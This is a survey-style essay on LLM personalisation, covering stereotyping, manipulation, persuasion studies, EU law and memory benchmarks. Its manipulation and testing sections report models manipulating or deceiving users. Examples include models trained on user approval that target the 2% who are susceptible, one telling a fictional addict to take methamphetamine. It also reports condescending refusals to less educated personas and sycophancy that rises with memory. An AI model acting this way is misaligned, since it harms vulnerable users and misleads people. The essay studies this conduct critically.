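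A chatbot may have no other clue to a user's background than a name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite an OpenAI finding that the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory. They gave language models 900 first names from 30 countries and asked general questions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether each answer favoured the culture of the name's country. Because answers can favour a culture even without a name, the researchers subtracted that baseline:

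effect of the name = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share without it

Names raised the share of answers that presumed a culture from about 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Most answers still did not presume a culture, but Japanese, Korean, Indian and Russian names had much stronger effects than average.

When several countries share a name, the models' answers usually favoured one or two of those countries. Suggestions for "Mark" favoured the United States in about 10% of cases and Canada in about 1%. When the models had to name a single country, they assigned 92.5% of the Canadian names to other countries, even though they had included Canada in a longer list of guesses. Pawar and colleagues call this the flattening of cultural identities. For a name like Mark, however, the United States is the best single guess because it has far more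 people than Canada. The mistake is acting on one guess when the name fits several countries, and a Canadian called Mark would be better off if the agent made no guess.

### Correcting a wrong inference

A model can keep making a wrong inference about a user after the user has stated the truth. Neplenbroek and colleagues found this with simulated users who raised topics stereotypically associated with a different gender or race from the one they had stated. A probe of Gemma 2's internal state often identified the stereotyped group instead of the stated one. For white users, for example, it identified the stereotyped group in at least 56% of cases and the stated one in at most 39%. This also affected Gemma's answers. When the topics clashed with a user's stated gender, the model mentioned the wrong gender in 8% to 26% more of its answers to questions such as requests for advice or a story.

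The researchers tried to correct this by steering the model. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a chosen factor and added the result to the model's internal state as it wrote its answer. At the end of the conversation, the model rated the stated group as the most likely in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in all of them. If the factor was too large, the answer broke down until it contained only the group's name.

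Steering worked much less well for users who had not stated their identity. When the researchers steered the model towards "no information", its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Replacing a wrong guess with a right one therefore seems easier than stopping a model from guessing. Asking users to state their race or gender would be a poor solution, since it would give the agent more information that they may not want it to use.

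### Whether real conversations have the same effect

Simulated users who bring up stereotyped topics six times in a row give a model unusually strong hints about who they are. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) instead used more than 34,000 real chatbot conversations. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation, then compared three models' answers for different groups of users.

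The differences between groups were often statistically significant but very small. Where a model recommended significantly different salaries, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and was at most $571. On yes-or-no questions, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed between groups. Yet two individual conversations could lead to salary recommendations $20,000 apart.

The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. For example, whether someone had been talking about a job search or about travel mattered more than whether they were a man or a woman. The models are unlikely to have relied on accurate guesses about people's groups, since even a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency.

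These results weaken the claim that chatbots routinely identify people's groups from a conversation and treat them accordingly. But they also show that a chatbot's salary advice can change with a user's holiday plans, which are as irrelevant to a fair salary as gender is. Women and men choose somewhat different topics, so these arbitrary changes could still add up to differences between groups. Each answer also drew on only one earlier conversation, whereas a chatbot with memory might use hundreds.

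*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* gives another reason to be cautious about tests with simulated users. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and law, using questions whose correct answers did not depend on race or gender. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or direct statement, and the type of cue affected the answers more than the user's race did.

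In GPT-5.2's legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some cues and less favourable answers with others. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* likewise found that the choice among six cues could change conclusions about bias. A test that uses only names, or only dialect, therefore cannot establish how a model treats a racial group in general.

### Inferred political views

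A chatbot can also stereotype people by their opinions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used either custom instructions or memory to give ChatGPT a user's opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. These opinions were typical of Republican voters in some chats and the opposite in others, but the researchers never named a party. They then asked ChatGPT eight questions on other subjects.

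When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT with the conservative custom instructions recommended traditional values, church programmes, less regulation and secure borders. With the liberal ones, it recommended universal education, action on climate change and support for human rights. The opinions in the instructions did not mention immigration or religion. ChatGPT seems to have stereotyped the user by assuming they held the rest of a typical conservative or liberal voter's views. Its answers to questions about scientific news and the effects of climate change were much more similar.

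The researchers also compared the wording of the answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Conservative and liberal answers had an average similarity of 0.24, about the same as the 0.23 between answers based on the same conservative opinions, one through memory and one through custom instructions. This measure therefore cannot separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation. The researchers also asked most questions only once in each condition. The evidence for an effect of politics comes from reading a few dozen answers, some of which differ strikingly.

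Users who write their opinions into custom instructions are asking the chatbot to take those opinions into account, but someone who states that they oppose abortion has not asked for advice that assumes a view on border walls. They may also not notice the assumption, because an answer that matches their politics can look like common sense.

### Worse answers for some users

Stereotyping can also lower the quality of an answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short descriptions of invented users before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The users differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin, none of which changes the correct answer.

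Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no description of the user. When the user was described as less educated, it scored about 92% for Americans and about 80% for Iranians. GPT-4's score fell only from about 96% to 93% or 94%, regardless of the user's country. Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no description. It declined to tell a user described as a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs, although it told other users. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

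Part of this may have happened because Claude took the description as a character to play, since it came directly before the question, in the first person and sometimes in broken English. When asked how to invest and beat inflation, Claude replied in broken English that people in its village did not worry about such matters. But in other refusals it addressed the user directly and wrote that the terms seemed too technical for someone from a small village. There, Claude over-adapted to a belief about what less educated people can understand, which leaves them less informed.

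Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have contributed, because people who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes. They also acknowledge that their descriptions were caricatures. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures do not describe current chatbots.

### BASIS-Bench

Most tests cover either unwanted stereotyping or wanted adaptation, so a model can do well on the first kind by failing to adapt, or on the second by stereotyping. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* introduced BASIS-Bench in 2026 to cover both, and tested eight models that accept spoken input. In the stereotyping test, a model is given a spoken sentence and chooses the most appropriate of three continuations: one that fits a stereotype of the speaker's group, one that contradicts it, and one that is irrelevant.

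The researchers built the test from an existing set of questions and removed many flawed ones. In one removed question, an 80-year-old woman either sorted her old love letters or taught her grandchildren poker, so a model's choice could have reflected her gender as much as her age. They kept 67 of the 106 age questions and used only male voices, some young and some elderly. In some runs, only the voice indicated the speaker's age, and in others the prompt also stated whether the speaker was young or elderly.

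The test's score, ICAT, runs from 0 to 100. When S is the percentage of stereotyped choices and A the percentage that contradict the stereotype, the published results fit this formula:

ICAT = 2 × the smaller of S and A

A model that chose the stereotyped continuation half the time and the opposite one half the time would have an ICAT score of 100. When the prompt stated that the speaker was elderly, Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotyped continuation 85.3% of the time (S) and the opposite one 14.7% of the time (A), so it scored 2 × 14.7 = 29.4. A model with these percentages reversed would also score 29.4, so ICAT measures the size of the imbalance, and only S and A show its direction.

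The last column of this table comes from a separate test of requested adaptation, in which the model had to answer young or elderly adults in a formal, expert style.

| Model | Elderly voices recognised | Stereotyped choices, voice only | Stereotyped choices, age stated | ICAT, age stated | Correct style for adults, age stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 88.4 | 57.5% |
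| Audio Flamingo Next | 85.8% | 43.8% | 64.3% | 70.4 | 46.9% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 10.5% | 44.5% | 65.0% | 55.8 | 73.8% |
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% | 40.6 | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.6% | 52.6% | 67.3% | 65.4 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% | 29.4 | 82.0% |
| Step-Audio2 | 29.9% | 50.5% | 68.4% | 62.7 | 41.7% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% | 48.6 | 76.0% |

Stating that a speaker was elderly raised stereotyped choices by 20.1 percentage points on average, from about 50% to 70%, while stating that a speaker was young raised them by 9.2 points. Stating the speaker's gender raised them by 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men.

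Some models had looked fair only because they did not recognise the speaker's age. Voxtral recognised few elderly voices and made balanced choices until the prompt stated the speaker's age. Qwen3-Omni usually recognised elderly voices when asked to, but the speaker's age hardly affected its choices until it was given in writing. The models stereotyped elderly speakers about as much when given a transcript and an age label instead of a recording, so most of the effect comes from the underlying language model rather than the sound of the voice.

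The models also adapted much better on request when the trait was stated. In one test, they had to choose health advice or products for men or for women, depending on the speaker's gender. On average, the eight models chose correctly for 76% of women and 39% of men from the voice alone, and for 99% of women and 94% of men when gender was stated. When age was stated, the share of adults who got an answer in the adult style rose from 37% to 62%.

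The models that adapted best on request also tended to stereotype most. The four with the lowest ICAT scores for elderly speakers were the four best at giving adults the right style. This is probably because these models make more use of any label in the prompt, whether or not the task calls for it. Eight models are too few to show that the trade-off is unavoidable, and Audio Flamingo 3 was a partial exception, with little stereotyping and a middling score for adults. Developers might be able to train a model to use a label only when the user wants it to.

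The stereotyping test is a limited guide to how agents treat people, because the model had to predict what the speaker would say next rather than give the speaker advice. A model might expect an elderly man to talk about his memory and still explain investments to him in full. The prompt also mentioned the speaker's age for no obvious reason, which may have suggested that age should affect the choice.

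Chatbots often receive a user's age as a line in a profile or a saved memory. If a developer adds a 75-year-old's age to every prompt, it may influence answers to questions where age is irrelevant. The software around the model could instead include her age only when she asks about something it affects, such as a pension.

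## When tailoring becomes manipulation

An agent that stereotypes a user usually has too little evidence about them. Better evidence would fix that, but it could also reveal the user's weaknesses, so an agent could avoid every stereotype and still manipulate the user. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether an agent's behavior counts as manipulation can depend on the definition used.

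### What makes an influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Such influence can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, because they act on someone else's plan while believing the decision was their own.

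In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation can also be open. In one example, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there. She can see what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows how the targeting works, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

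If manipulation has to be secret, it also follows that a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated a buyer who sees through it. This is odd, because he did exactly what he would have done to a more trusting customer. Klenk worries that governments that accept the secrecy requirement will teach the public to spot tricks instead of regulating the companies that use them.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this account, one person manipulates another if they try to make them do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them a reason to. This can happen even when good reasons exist. For example, a parent may know that a child needs sleep but get the child to bed by a method that explains nothing. Klenk treats "manipulation" as a morally neutral word and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

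On a third approach, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), last revised in 2026, explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If "bypass" means avoiding a person's reasoning completely, only things like hypnosis and subliminal messages count as manipulation, and the father's guilt trip does not. If it covers any non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview also count.

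Joel Rudinow's 1978 account covers more of the cases. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Critics object that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle answered in 2025 that both lead the person to make a mistake. A deceived person forms a false belief or feels an unsuitable emotion, while a person under pressure gives in against their better judgement.

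### Three cases

An agent can frame a health message in terms of the user's values. Suppose a 72-year-old woman asks an agent whether to get a flu vaccine. The agent has stored that she looks after her newborn granddaughter and puts her family first. It tells her that the vaccine would make her less likely to catch flu and pass it to the baby.

She may not realise that the agent chose this reason for her, so the influence is partly hidden. But caring about a grandchild is not a weakness, and the reason is true, relevant and easy to check. The message is therefore not manipulative by the accounts of Susser and colleagues, Rudinow or Noggle. It would become manipulative if the agent exaggerated the danger to the baby.

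Klenk judges whether a message is manipulative by how it was chosen. Suppose a health company tries 20 messages on each type of user, and its software keeps whichever one leads to the most appointments. The software would have kept a frightening falsehood if that had worked better, so the woman got an honest reason only by luck. This seems a fair criticism of the company's method, even if her message did no harm. The company could answer it by testing only messages that give true and relevant reasons.

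A meal-delivery company's sales agent notices that a man writes late at night, mentions no friends or family, and keeps chatting after placing his order. It classifies him as lonely, tells him it has missed him, and offers him a year's subscription.

This is manipulation on every account, because the man does not know about the classification, the agent is exploiting his loneliness, and being missed is no reason to buy a year of meals. The accounts would disagree only if the agent told him that it is being affectionate because lonely customers tend to subscribe. The agent would then no longer be manipulating him on the covert view, but it still would be on Rudinow's and Klenk's accounts. Rudinow and Klenk seem right, since learning why the agent is friendly does not make him less lonely.

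Companies have had similar tools for years. *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites journalists who found that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless". *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played a customer-service agent and tried to steer people towards one of two books. In another, models drew personal information out of users and then put sponsored content in their replies. With GPT-4o, 13% more participants said the model had influenced them than when it showed no adverts. This result covers only influence that participants noticed, so it could miss the unnoticed influence that most worries Susser and colleagues.

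**ChatGPT softened a political answer to match the user's politics.** When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT for the world's three biggest problems, it put climate change first for the user with liberal opinions. For the user with conservative opinions, it put environmental damage third when the opinions were in memory. When they were in custom instructions, it left environmental damage off the list and put technological disruption and misinformation third. Chance may explain some of this difference.

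A softened answer is covert, but it doesn't obviously exploit a weakness, and nobody seems to be trying to change the user's mind, so it fits the definition of sycophancy better than that of manipulation. Manipulation fits better if the company trains its agent to keep people subscribed and the agent learns that agreeable answers do this. The answer then serves a purpose the user doesn't know about, and it gives them no reason to stay subscribed.

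An agent can adapt a political answer without misleading anyone. When explaining a carbon tax, it could start with the cost to small businesses for one user and the effect on emissions for another. As long as both users get the same estimates of costs and emissions, each can reach their own conclusion. But if the agent leaves out the estimate a user would dislike, it has made part of the decision for them.

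### The view that this is ordinary good communication

Good teachers, doctors and friends adjust what they say to suit the listener, which Sacks called recipient design. An agent that didn't do this would explain things badly. On this view, the health message is competent communication, and if it counted as manipulation, so would most human conversation.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further in a 2025 book, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad. People constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and get past awkward moments, which Cohen calls a "social lubricant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a broad definition only changes the question from what counts as manipulation to which kinds of manipulation are wrong.

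Another defence of tailoring is that an agent has to frame its answers somehow, so it may as well choose the words that suit the user. But the fact that every answer influences people does not excuse choosing the influence that best serves the speaker. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a surgeon describing an operation has to put either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, but can still give both figures.

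French Canadian listeners judged a speaker's switch to French by the motive behind it, which suggests a practical test for manipulation. Tailoring passes if the message would still work, and the user would still accept it, after the agent explained why it had chosen those words. An agent recommending a vaccine could say "I mentioned your granddaughter because you told me you look after her" without weakening its advice. A sales agent that told a customer it had "missed" them would probably lose the sale if it explained why it said so. A guilt trip can still work after full disclosure, so a second test is needed to check whether the message plays on a weakness. Most ordinary adaptation passes both tests.

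### Whether knowing the user makes a model more persuasive

If personal information made models much more persuasive, tailoring would be dangerous almost regardless of who used it. Three experiments have tested this with real people, and their results appear to differ.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in online debates of about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Each person's opponent was GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the 600 debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

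When GPT-4 had information about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without that information. This means that when GPT-4 and the human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, which was not statistically significant. The information did not detectably make human opponents more persuasive.

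This result does not show that personal data makes a model more persuasive, though many readers took it as proof. To show that, GPT-4 with the data has to beat GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported that it did (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the figure to p = 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Only 150 people debated each version, so the experiment could not distinguish a very large benefit from none.

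*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used a much larger sample, 8,587 Americans. Most read one message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on one of four political issues. Some messages were generic. Others used one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion and party, and GPT-4 had instructions not to reveal the tailoring. Another group read messages tailored to somebody else.

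Generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points compared with reading nothing, correctly tailored messages by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The gap between generic and correctly tailored messages was not significant overall, but the tailored messages did significantly worse on two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO. Using more facts made no clear difference. People aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did. This deserves a follow-up because the researchers found no such difference for gender, education or party.

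Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument on an issue may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have represented each group's beliefs inaccurately. Or it may have represented the typical view of a group such as Democrats accurately, but written stereotyped messages that put off individual members. The last two explanations fit the evidence that models predict individuals poorly from group labels.

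The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tested three ways of personalising the replies: putting the user's opinion and their written reasons for it into the prompt, training a model on conversations labelled with personal details, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that user. Personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. A typical conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points.

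| Experiment | People | What the model knew | Tailored compared with untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 150 for each version of GPT-4 | Six demographic and political facts | Odds of agreement 48.7% higher (−2.9% to +127.6%) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 in all conditions | One to nine demographic and political facts | 1.37 points lower, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 in all conditions | The user's opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine further facts | 0.43 points higher (0.22 to 0.64) |

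The results hardly conflict when each experiment compares the same model with and without personal data. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it also reflects GPT-4's other strengths. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly reports that models outperformed humans at writing appeals for donations across levels of personalisation. Both findings are evidence that models write persuasively, but not that personal data is the reason.

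The type of data may also matter. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were effective in marketing, politics and health when matched to psychological traits such as personality and moral values. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found political adverts more effective when they matched the reader's personality. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz therefore argued that Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring because they used only simple demographic facts.

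Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have this information but seldom personality scores. They added that several of the studies on the other side had not measured attitude change in a large randomised experiment. This matters because people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of agents that secretly adapt to bodily signals, describes experiments in which an agent's personality or emotional language changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

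The measured effect of personal data in conversations may also be small because a model that starts with no information about someone soon gets some, as the person objects, asks questions and explains what worries them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the gain from having information in advance, which is only part of the gain from adapting. In the same experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. Part of that difference may come from responding to the individual, although conversations also give a model more time to make its case.

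Information did persuade people. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to use moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, made them less persuasive than the basic instruction did. So an agent that framed the flu vaccine in terms of the user's values might persuade her less than one that gave her more evidence, although this study didn't test health messages.

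When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. But a user who hears 25 claims in nine minutes cannot check them all. For a typical adult discussing politics, this looks more dangerous than an agent that knows their age. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change in their views.

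### How training on approval can single out susceptible users

Those experiments measured average effects across people who were mostly not in distress. An agent that has no effect on most users can still seriously harm a few, and training can teach it to identify those users.

Suppose a company trains an agent to get the highest possible rating from its users, and that 2% of them like having their bad ideas praised. These invented ratings show what each group gives to each kind of answer:

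| | Honest advice | Praise for a bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 8 | 3 |
| Susceptible users (2%) | 4 | 10 |

If the agent is honest with everyone, its average rating is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92. If it praises everyone, the average is 3.14. But if it can tell the groups apart and praises only the susceptible users, the average is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 10 = 8.04. Training for ratings therefore rewards the agent for noticing who is susceptible and treating them differently. The company would see the average rise by only 0.12, and a tester who behaved like most users would see nothing wrong.

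In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy, travel booking and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. One told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

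The researchers tried to prevent manipulation by mixing in safety training and having another language model filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned to manipulate more subtly.

The users were simulated, and the researchers rewarded approval more directly than a careful company would. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often commercial agents behave this way. Still, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed that badly weighted feedback can make a real product sycophantic.

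Accounts of manipulation that require a manipulator with a plan do not fit these results well. Nobody at the company decided to encourage addicts, and the model probably did not intend anything in the way a salesman does. Klenk's account fits better because the company chose a training method that rewards approval whether or not the answers give users good reasons. It also places responsibility on the people who chose that method.

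### Whether memory makes an agent more agreeable

An agent with a record of what a user thinks can treat that user differently without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* tested this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The researchers gave models either no context, the earlier conversations, or a short memory profile based on those conversations. They looked at two kinds of sycophancy: excessive agreement, such as telling users they were in the right in a personal dispute, and mirroring, in which the model's explanations reflect the user's political views.

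Context usually made the models agree more. Memory profiles had the largest effect, with a reported increase of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is worrying for companies that store summaries of their users, because a summary may describe only a person to please and omit the disagreements and doubts in the original conversations.

Knowledge of the user does not fully explain why models become more agreeable. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them artificial conversations unrelated to the user, and Llama 4 Scout's agreeableness rose by 15%. A long conversation may itself make a model more compliant. Mirroring of the user's political views, by contrast, increased only when the model could accurately infer those views.

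The study had 38 participants, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Its results differed between models, so developers may be able to reduce the effect without removing memory. An agent could use stored facts to plan a diet but ignore the user's profile when asked who was right in an argument.

### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. A system falls under this ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

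- it exploits a vulnerability that is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation
- it materially distorts the person's behaviour, as its objective or its effect
- the distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban on exploiting vulnerability risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Another clause bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. That clause protects everyone, but it applies only when such a technique is used. Because the ban on exploiting vulnerability has no such condition, it can cover influence that is completely open.

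The words "or its effect" matter for systems trained on approval, because a company cannot escape the ban by pointing out that nobody meant the agent to target susceptible users. The Act makes some allowance for distortions caused by factors outside the company's control, but a company controls how it trains its agent.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in the same month, show how it interprets the law. Their examples include a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges and a system that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and small harms can add up over time. Social or economic situations include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, and may include temporary problems such as unemployment or heavy debt.

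The guidelines say that loneliness is not such a situation, because anyone can experience it. This ban therefore does not cover the lonely man and his meal subscription, although the clause on manipulative techniques might. A regulator applying that clause would still have to show significant harm, and a year of unwanted meals may not be enough. If the agent persuaded a woman with dementia to sign away her savings, the ban on exploiting vulnerability would clearly apply.

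The Act also omits weaknesses such as grief, low self-esteem and a longing for approval, which can make a person easy to exploit but need not be due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The softened political answer is also unlikely to qualify, since it rarely does significant harm to any one person, even if millions of such answers leave voters less well informed. The Act does not prohibit ordinary advertising that complies with other laws, so consumer and data protection law will govern much of what a sales agent does with a customer's profile.

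## How personalisation is tested

Most tests of personalisation check whether an agent uses the facts it has stored about a user, but not whether it leaves them out when they are irrelevant. If an agent has stored the fact that a 72-year-old is saving for her granddaughter's university fees, it should use that fact when she asks how to invest $20,000 but not when she asks how to boil an egg.

### What the main tests reward

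LaMP, short for Language Model Personalization, tests how well a model matches what a user has already done. It has six public tasks, including tagging films, writing headlines and rating products (*Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, 2026). In the product task, the model gets a user's history and predicts how many stars, from 1 to 5, that user gave another product (*Reflective Personalization Optimization*, 2025). One score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predictions and the real ratings, so lower is better. If a user gave three products 4, 2 and 5 stars and the model predicted 5, 2 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the score is 1. For headlines and other writing tasks, the score is the overlap between the model's words and a reference text.

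Researchers still use LaMP. *Less Is Personal* (2026), for example, used it with a recent model, Qwen3.5-9B. But a model can predict what someone did without helping them. If it has learned that a user gives every thriller five stars, it will score well even if the user is tired of thrillers and wants to try something else.

PrefEval tests whether an agent follows a preference that the user mentioned earlier. In one example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. An agent that recommends a jazz club fails. For *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions, expressed each preference in three ways, and put unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. Another model then judges the reply, which passes only if it is helpful and does not violate the preference.

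On PrefEval's restaurant questions, after ten turns of unrelated conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each passed 7% of the time and OpenAI's o1-preview passed 50%. When the researchers added a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preference, the pass rates rose to 45%, 91% and 98% respectively. The models had usually kept the information but failed to apply it. These models are now old, and with the reminder they didn't have to work out for themselves that a preference mattered, as an agent normally does. PrefEval can't test whether a model can judge when a preference matters, because its designers wrote every question so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference.

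*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which covers preferences that change. It has 20 invented people and more than 180 conversation histories. In a typical item, a user might give up running for swimming after an injury and later ask for weekend ideas, and the agent would have to choose the reply that suits a swimmer. The questions are multiple choice and the score is the percentage correct, according to *PersonaVLM* (2026). *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that even the best models of the time struggled with long histories and changing preferences. Here too, every question depends on something the user has said, so the agent never has to decide whether to use that information.

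LoCoMo tests recall over long dialogues. Its conversations, between two invented characters, average 600 turns over up to 32 sessions, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). Models generated the conversations and people checked them. *EffGen* (2026) illustrates the test with a speaker who suggests booking a hotel in Prague for 12 to 15 June, and the agent has to give the dates 32 turns later. Researchers score the answer by its overlap with the reference answer or use another model to judge whether it is right.

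LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but researchers usually score only 1,540 of them, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does. The other 446 are "adversarial" questions, which *RecMem* (2026) describes as tricking the model with false premises. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) leaves them out partly because most of the memory systems it compares do not support them. Yet these are the questions that test whether an agent recognises that its memory contains no answer. Without them, an agent is not penalised for bringing up a stored fact at every opportunity. A high score shows that the agent can find stored facts, but not whether it will bring them up when they are irrelevant, such as mentioning a trip to Prague when the user asks for a soup recipe.

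### OP-Bench

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether agents use memory when they shouldn't. It treats the 20 speakers in LoCoMo's conversations as users. Models wrote new questions for these users, and human reviewers selected 1,700.

| Failure | Items | Example | How an agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 418 | A keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS | It brings cooking into the answer |
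| Repetition | 882 | A user who works from home asks several questions about productivity | It gives nearly the same answer each time |
| Sycophancy | 400 | An engineer at an electric car company asks whether electric cars never cause any emissions | It agrees |

A hundred of the irrelevance items are "baiting" questions, which seem related to the user's interests but are not. For example, a software engineer asks what to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew, and an agent might wrongly suggest coding. Half of the sycophancy items refer to something the user never said, such as having studied in Germany, to test whether the agent claims to remember it.

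One user, Evan, asked what role young voters play in elections. GPT-4o-mini, using stored memories, compared each young vote to the "small healthy swaps" Evan was making, then asked whether his children were starting to follow politics.

A judge model scores irrelevance and sycophancy from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. For repetition, a program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares every pair of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for answers with the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones:

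repetition score = 1 − average similarity of all pairs of answers

Suppose a user asks how to plan a working day, how to stay focused and how to deal with distractions, and the agent recommends walking the dog each time. If the similarities between the three pairs of answers are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the score, which is one minus the average, is 0.3. If the agent instead gives different advice each time, and the similarities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the score is 0.6.

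This score measures how alike the answers are, whatever the reason. Even without memory, the six models that Hu and colleagues tested scored only 62 to 72 out of 100, probably because the questions to each user shared a topic. An agent could also raise its score by giving off-topic answers.

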